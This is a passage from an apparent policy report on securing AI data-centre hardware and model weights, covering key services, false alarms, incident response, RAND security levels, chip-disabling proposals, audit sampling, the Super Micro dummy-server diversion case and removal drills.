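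The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes this problem in general terms, noting that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. At their highest security level, Nevo and colleagues would not let staff break a security rule even to get a failed system running again. This restriction is easier to accept if the system rarely stops without good reason.

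A graded response avoids most of the disruption. After one failed check, the key service releases no new keys to the server, but the current job continues while staff investigate. If a different kind of evidence also suggests something is wrong, the server erases its memory and a spare takes over from the last checkpoint. Before erasing its memory, the suspect server can save its work by encrypting a checkpoint with a public key. It doesn't need permission to read anything back, because the matching private key is held in the key service.

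If the key service is down for more than an hour, every server loses the weights and the training run stops. The owner therefore needs at least two key services, with separate power and network connections. At their highest security level, Nevo and colleagues allow no system for recovering keys, so losing the key makes the data permanently unreadable. An owner that follows this advice should keep another copy of the model at a second site under a different key.

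### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 devices, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm on any given day. The operator should then expect about 100 false alarms a day. Investigating each one for 20 minutes would take 33 hours of staff time a day, or more than four full shifts. If thieves take one device a year, staff will investigate about 36,500 false alarms for one real theft, and they will probably have stopped looking carefully long before the theft. The 0.1% is an assumption, since operators don't appear to publish their real rates.

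Now suppose the operator acts only when two independent signals, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, fail on the same day. The chance that both fail by mistake is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That gives one false alarm every ten days, or about 37 a year, which is few enough for staff to take each one seriously.

Requiring both signals, however, means missing more thefts. If each signal detects 95% of thefts, both will detect only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so the operator misses about twice as many as with one signal. This is another reason for the graded response. One signal is enough to stop issuing new keys, which disrupts little and is easy to undo, but erasing memory or calling the police should require both.

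The signals are often not fully independent. A missing attestation report and a missing reply to a landmark server can have the same cause, because both messages probably travel through the same cable, switch and firewall. If one in ten failures of the first signal also disables the second, the operator gets ten false alarms a day, a hundred times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. A missing report combined with an open rack door is better evidence, because a network fault would explain only the missing report.

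A single failure can also set off many alarms at once. When a switch that connects 32 servers with eight accelerators each fails, all 256 accelerators stop reporting. Staff should treat that as one event but not dismiss it, because a thief could cause an outage to hide the removal of one server. When the outage ends, someone has to confirm that all 32 servers are back and pass the identity check.

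### The first minutes, hours and days

In an earlier example, a server went missing after both of its connections dropped at 02:14 on a Sunday. The company discovered the loss only when it compared its inventory lists. The table shows how it could have responded when the connections dropped, alongside the same steps for a lost laptop.

| Time | Missing training server | Lost laptop |
|---|---|---|
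| 02:14 | The key service automatically stops releasing keys to it | The company doesn't know yet |
| Within 5 minutes | An operator checks the rack sensor and camera, and a guard goes to the rack | The employee's phone call is the confirmation |
| Within 15 minutes | Staff withdraw its keys and logins, and cut neighbouring machines off from the weights | Staff cancel its logins and queue a lock or wipe |
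| Within an hour | Staff copy the logs and footage, and stop their automatic deletion | The last check-in is usually enough |
| Same day | Staff search the site and contact repairers, the police, the insurer and the manufacturer | Someone rings the lost property office |
| Following days | The company works out whether anyone could have read the weights, and sends any legal notices | The employee gets a new laptop |

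The times for reaching the rack are demanding but have a precedent. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the rule for US intelligence facilities, which requires a response to an intrusion alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in an approved container. They also require two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems. In the Sunday example, the door log showed one person alone in the hall.

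To withdraw a server's keys, staff refuse its next request for them and cancel any passwords and certificates it holds for the storage system. They also mark its accelerators as missing so that nobody can enrol them again unnoticed. Cancelling the passwords and certificates is equivalent to cancelling the saved logins on a laptop. Wiping the laptop has no real equivalent for a server, because the server's drives are already unreadable without the key.

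Neighbouring machines need checking because whoever removed the server was standing next to them. That person may have swapped a network card in the server above, and may even have taken the missing server as a distraction. But cutting off too many machines is expensive, at $20,000 an hour in the training example. The company could start by cutting off and checking the machines in the same rack and any that shared a login with the missing server, and widen the search only if it finds evidence of tampering.

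Staff need to secure the records early, because the thief may be an administrator who can edit them. For the fourth of their five security levels, Nevo and colleagues recommend making logs impossible to alter, for example by sending them through a one-way link to a separate network. The company should also note any difference between the clocks of the door system, the switches and the cameras. If one clock is four minutes slow, the logs may wrongly seem to rule out the thief.

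Searchers should consider innocent explanations from the start. Someone may have taken the server for repair and forgotten the permit, and that person will admit it sooner if the company doesn't punish honest mistakes. Nevo and colleagues likewise say that employees should be able to report lost devices very easily and without blame.

Who else must be told depends on what was in the server. The manufacturer can watch later attestation reports for the identifiers of the server's eight accelerators. The GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the accelerators were exported, the company may also have to report the incident to export authorities. Nevo and colleagues recommend telling law enforcement about even a suspected severe breach. They include this at their second security level,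 so they don't reserve it for the most secure developers.

The company can then use the key service's log to judge how serious the loss is. If the log shows that only enrolled servers in approved places received the key, and the missing drives held only encrypted copies, the company has probably lost $400,000 worth of hardware but kept its model secret. If the log shows a key release that nobody can explain, the company should assume that the thief can read the weights, which no later command can reverse.

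### Returning a recovered machine to service

A company can usually erase a recovered laptop, reinstall the software and reuse it. A recovered training server needs more caution because its firmware may have been altered. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies an accelerator's firmware can disable its memory isolation and attestation, both of which the key service relies on.

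The server should stay disconnected while staff open it and compare every part with the enrolment record and photographs. At their highest security level, Nevo and colleagues call for frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. The same checks suit a recovered server. Staff then replace the drives, reinstall all firmware from a trusted copy and run the full identity check on an isolated network. Someone who didn't do this work should approve the server's return to service.

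Even after these checks, the owner can't rule out a skilled alteration. If the owner can account for the whole absence, for example because a repairer signed for the server, it can return to its previous use once it passes. After an unexplained absence, it probably shouldn't handle unpublished weights again. Scrapping a $400,000 server is wasteful, though, when it could run published models on a network with no access to unpublished weights.

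### RAND's levels and their successors

Nevo and colleagues based their 2024 recommendations partly on interviews with 32 experts. They described five security levels, each of which adds to the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures on keys and custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights where practical; log access to them |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hold keys in a key management system; deactivate lost devices remotely; make all network devices trackable |
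| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few central places, on dedicated machines behind two locked entrances or guarded checkpoints |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Run models in protected hardware that creates and holds the key |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Allow no key recovery; inspect devices often; let nobody work alone |

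Nevo and colleagues call for devices to be "trackable" at level 2 in order to find those with problems such as unencrypted disks or weak login protection, not to monitor their location. Custody at the higher levels mostly means guarding a room, and none of the levels makes access to weights depend on a device's measured location.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed on confidential computing, the use of protected hardware at level 4, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024.

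Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft adapts NIST's catalogue of controls but omits the two on location, CM-8(8) and PE-20. The omission is weak evidence of their views, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare.

The draft also requires each group of machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights to sit in a single building with no outside network connection. It forbids links between these groups, so any large transfer of weights must travel on encrypted drives. This is a strong defence against remote theft, but it makes the chain of custody for those drives much more important.

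RAND has also continued this work. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and on the SL5 draft at its July workshop on AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to research methods. Tracking hardware does little to protect these methods, because someone can reveal them in a short conversation.

### What AI developers say they do

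The security plans that Anthropic (2023) added to its Responsible Scaling Policy page in October 2024 mention hardware custody only for employees' devices, which the company buys directly from vetted manufacturers. To protect weights, the plans describe temporary access that other people must approve, fake weights to attract intruders, and regular searches of Anthropic's premises. They don't mention tracking accelerators. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding. It brought the security standard they were written for into force in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*).

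That month, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard has to stop. An insider with access to a data hall is the person best placed to carry a drive out, so this exclusion is a significant gap in protection against physical theft. The company has since rewritten the policy. The changes it lists for version 3.3, from May 2026, concern biological and chemical weapons, reports on individual models, and terminology.

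OpenAI's May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed keeping weights encrypted until authorised accelerators load them, and listed bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out of data centres. It also suggested research into remote switches that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. These were proposals for the industry, and OpenAI didn't say how many it had adopted.

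The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale and recommend a higher level as a model's dangerous abilities grow. They leave out the detailed controls that would show how the company tracks its hardware. Developers have good reasons not to publish such details, so outsiders can learn little about actual practice from the three companies' documents. They have no basis in those documents for assuming that any of the companies ties its keys to a location.

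### The dispute over remote disabling

Withdrawing a key stops a server from reading one owner's weights, but a smuggler can still use the server to run other models. Some US lawmakers have therefore considered controls on the chip itself. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a 2025 proposal to combine location checks with restrictions that would stop a chip from booting when it shouldn't.

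The argument for disabling diverted chips is that finding one achieves little if nobody can recover it. US officials can't seize an accelerator once it is in China, and it may provide useful computing power for years. A chip that won't start is worth almost nothing to a smuggler. Chips could also need a new licence every few months, so that one hidden from the network would eventually stop working.

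Nvidia's warning that built-in controls would help hackers applies to such a switch too. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., also objected that the owner couldn't remove the control, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. A key service that a developer runs for its own weights avoids this objection, because the owner chooses and controls it.

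Some of Nvidia's examples are less convincing. Reber listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the products that use Nvidia GPUs, but the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. The parking-brake comparison also fits an honest buyer better than one who lied about where the chips were going.

Export Compliance Daily reported that the 2025 version of the bill wouldn't require a kill switch, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* described it as leaving open the possibility of one later. Both descriptions also fit the June 2026 version.

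False alarms are a better argument against disabling chips than the car comparison. With a 0.1% daily error rate, an automatic switch would shut down 100 of every 100,000 accelerators each day, and most would belong to honest customers. A developer that mistakenly withholds its own keys loses computing time but can fix the problem itself, while a customer whose chip the manufacturer has disabled has to persuade the manufacturer to turn it back on, perhaps from another country and in the middle of a training run. Until someone has measured how often location checks fail on honest owners' machines, there is a good case for letting owners cut off access to their own weights, but a poor one for letting anyone else disable their chips.

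## Testing whether the controls work

Written procedures for a tracking programme describe only what staff are supposed to do, and they can look complete even if nobody has ever tried to take a server out of the building. An auditor, whether working for the owner, the manufacturer or a government, also needs figures from daily operation, in-person checks of a random sample of machines, and a simulated theft.

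### Figures to ask for

The auditor can start with coverage, the share of devices that have the controls their tier requires. A single company-wide figure can hide a serious gap. A company that tracks all of its 20,000 laptops and none of its 4,000 accelerators can truthfully report 83% coverage. The auditor should therefore ask for each tier's coverage separately. The auditor should take the number of devices in each tier from purchase records, minus any the company can prove it has sold or destroyed, because a server missing from the inventory would otherwise not count as a gap.

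Each device also needs a date for its last confirmed position. A signed identity report through a known switch port counts as confirmation, as does a person checking the machine in its slot, but an edit to the inventory doesn't. The auditor should ask for a list of the devices with the oldest dates, because an average can hide them. If 3,990 accelerators were confirmed today and ten were last confirmed 200 days ago, the average time since confirmation is half a day.

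The company should be able to list every unexplained mismatch between its records, with the date each one appeared. A few recent ones are normal. If there are none, the auditor should trace several closed cases, because someone may be closing cases by editing the inventory to match whatever is on the floor.

Drills or real incidents are needed to measure how long staff take to notice a removal, because a written policy gives only a target. The auditor should look at the slowest time as well as the typical one.

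The last list covers machines excused from checks, such as those in boxes, under repair or on isolated networks. Each exemption needs a reason, an approver and an end date. If 40 of the 4,000 accelerators are excused, up to 1% of the fleet could be missing even if the other 3,960 all pass. The auditor should therefore include excused machines in the sample.

### How many machines to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of the machines is missing. One random check fails to find a missing machine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector needs to bring that probability down to 5%:

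*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, this gives 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 checks. The formula is for a very large fleet. In a smaller one, slightly fewer checks are enough because each check removes a machine from those still to be searched.

| Share missing | Checks needed, very large fleet | Checks needed, fleet of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 1% | 299 | 288 |
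| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,108 |

A clean sample doesn't prove that nothing is missing. If 0.1% of a large fleet is missing, 299 checks have only a 26% chance of finding any of the missing machines. For an operator with 100,000 accelerators, 0.1% is 100 accelerators, worth $5 million at the earlier price of $50,000 each.

The checks must also be independent. If smugglers take whole servers, inspecting the 304 accelerators in 38 servers amounts to only 38 independent checks. If 1% of servers are missing, those checks have only a 32% chance of detecting a missing server.

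The inspector has to draw the sample, because the formula assumes that every machine is equally likely to be in it. An operator who chose the 299 machines could pick only ones that are present. The inspector should work from the manufacturer's sales records, and should generate the random numbers only after the operator has handed over a list of which accelerator is in which slot, so that nobody can rearrange machines to suit the numbers.

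The formula also assumes that inspectors never mistake a fake for the real machine. If they recognise a fake only half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299. If they rely on printed labels and the holder has moved the labels to fakes, they can check every machine and find nothing wrong. Each sampled accelerator therefore has to sign a fresh random number with its own key.

### The dummy servers

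The prosecution over diverted Super Micro servers involves fakes of this kind. In March 2026, prosecutors charged the company's co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, each with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a front company based in Southeast Asia bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers, and a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China.

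Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, including some in a rented warehouse for the company's own audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly relabelled some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, so the officer may not have been fooled.

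As purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The Taiwan manager then allegedly helped control access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

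Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the March charges. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes the case considerably stronger, but the details of the inspections still come from the indictment.

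The table applies the checks described in earlier sections to the dummies as prosecutors describe them.

| Check | Would it have exposed the dummies? |
|---|---|
| Counting boxes | No, because there was a replica for each missing server |
| Reading serial numbers | No, because the labels had been moved |
| Reading the lease | No, if the lease was false |
| Opening the case | Probably, if the inspector knew what should be inside |
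| Timing a signed reply over the network | Not by itself; silence would also fit a real server in a box |
| Switching the server on and making each accelerator sign | Yes, because a replica has no key |
| Comparing the signed identifiers with the sales record | Yes, and it would also expose genuine accelerators borrowed from another server |

The inspectors wouldn't have needed a large sample. If even half the servers in the warehouse were dummies, five random checks by key would have found at least one dummy 97% of the time. But a warehouse may not have suitable power, so the inspector may have to seal the chosen servers and take them to a data centre to switch them on.

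An auditor could also have asked why the servers were in storage. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a server with eight accelerators could earn up to about $11,500 a month, so leaving 1,000 of them in boxes could mean $11.5 million a month in lost rent. Construction delays can explain some of the time in storage, and Megaspeed's servers also sat in boxes for long periods, but the buyer should have evidence of a building with enough power. $2.5 billion buys roughly 6,000 servers at $400,000 each, and they would need around 60 megawatts under load. The auditor should confirm the supply with the electricity company instead of relying on the buyer's papers.

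The list of machines to sample must also include those a customer may have ordered through another company. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes an allegation that Super Micro's co-founder tried to get around a compliance hold on Megaspeed by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. An inspector who sampled only orders in Megaspeed's name would have missed any servers bought this way.

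### Announced and surprise visits

The indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee version of the bill lists "periodic" on-site audits or inventories as one acceptable form of proof. Rehman objects that this doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so a site could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman's model is nuclear inspection, which uses both surprise and scheduled visits.

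This is a fair criticism of the minimum the bill requires, but "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations. Surprise would have helped in the dummy-server case, because relabelling replicas takes time. It matters less when the inspector checks keys. A month's notice is enough time to print labels, but to pass a key check a smuggler would have to bring the right accelerators back from China. Notice is more useful to someone who has moved the accelerators to another building in the same city or needs to remove a hidden device.

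There are good practical reasons to announce some visits. The operator can have power ready for boxed servers, bring in staff who may open the racks, and avoid interrupting a customer's training run. US officials also need the operator's consent, and possibly the Malaysian government's, to enter a private building in Malaysia, although a supplier can make consent to short-notice visits a condition of sale.

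Regular visits also limit the longest gap between checks. Suppose an inspector visits a site once a year on average. With a fixed annual date, no diversion can go unchecked for more than a year, but the operator knows when the next visit will be. If the inspector instead gives the site a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, the operator can't rule out a visit in any month, but there is a 35% chance of no visit all year. A sensible compromise is one announced visit a year plus occasional surprise visits. The inspector can still keep the sample for an announced visit secret until arrival.

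Staff time for these visits would be cheap compared with the hardware. In its estimate for the bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) says each additional employee at the Bureau of Industry and Security would cost an average of $240,000 a year. If one inspector made 20 visits a year, each visit would cost about $12,000 before travel, or 3% of the price of one server.

### A removal drill

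In a removal drill, staff remove a server with permission but without warning the people who should notice. The company should choose an idle server with no model weights on its drives. The head of security, the hall manager, and any outside alarm company that might call the police know about the drill. Two technicians do the work, because a training server can weigh more than 100 kilograms. They carry a signed letter and a phone number, which they show as soon as anybody stops them.

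An observer records the time of each event. A first drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Technicians disconnect the server |
| 10:01 | The network monitor raises an alarm, and the key service stops releasing keys |
| 10:09 | The server reaches the loading dock |
| 10:12 | The dock guard lets it through without asking for a permit |
| 10:17 | The operator on duty opens the alarm |
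| 10:22 | A guard reaches the empty slot |

The automatic controls worked within a minute, so any encrypted weights would have been safe. But a real thief would have had the accelerators out of the building ten minutes before a guard reached the rack. The target set earlier for the whole response was five minutes. A faster sensor wouldn't have helped. The company needs to find out why the operator took 16 minutes to open the alarm and make the dock guard check permits.

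Later drills should test other controls. Staff can repeat the removal on a Sunday night, take a blank drive enrolled for the purpose, or swap one accelerator for a spare. They can also put a dummy with a copied label in a rack before a routine count. Repeating that test gives a rough estimate of how often the staff doing the count recognise a fake, which the auditor can use in the sampling calculation.

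Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving reliability. Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, by the same 95% standard as the sampling formula. At four drills a year, running 20 would take five years.

### Signs of a weak programme

Most of these signs are visible in the records within a day or two. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the auditor should confirm the cause before recommending a fix.

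| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Purchase records list more machines than the inventory | Staff enrol servers at installation instead of delivery |
| The company never finds a mismatch | Software or staff change the inventory to match the latest scan |
| The same machines are excused every quarter | Nobody set an end date or owns the problem |
| The dashboard shows passes but no accelerator identifiers | The company saves only the result of each identity check |
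| Alarms arrive quickly but staff open them late | There are too many false alarms, or nobody is on duty to read them |
| Every drill succeeds | Staff know the date in advance |
| The sales team or site manager chooses the auditor | People who benefit from a clean result control the audit |

Buying more sensors would fix few of these problems. If staff respond to alarms too late, the company may need to reduce the number of alarms. If the auditor is too lenient, the company may need one who reports to the board instead of the sales team. After the company makes a change, the auditor should repeat the test that exposed the problem, using a new sample or an unannounced drill.
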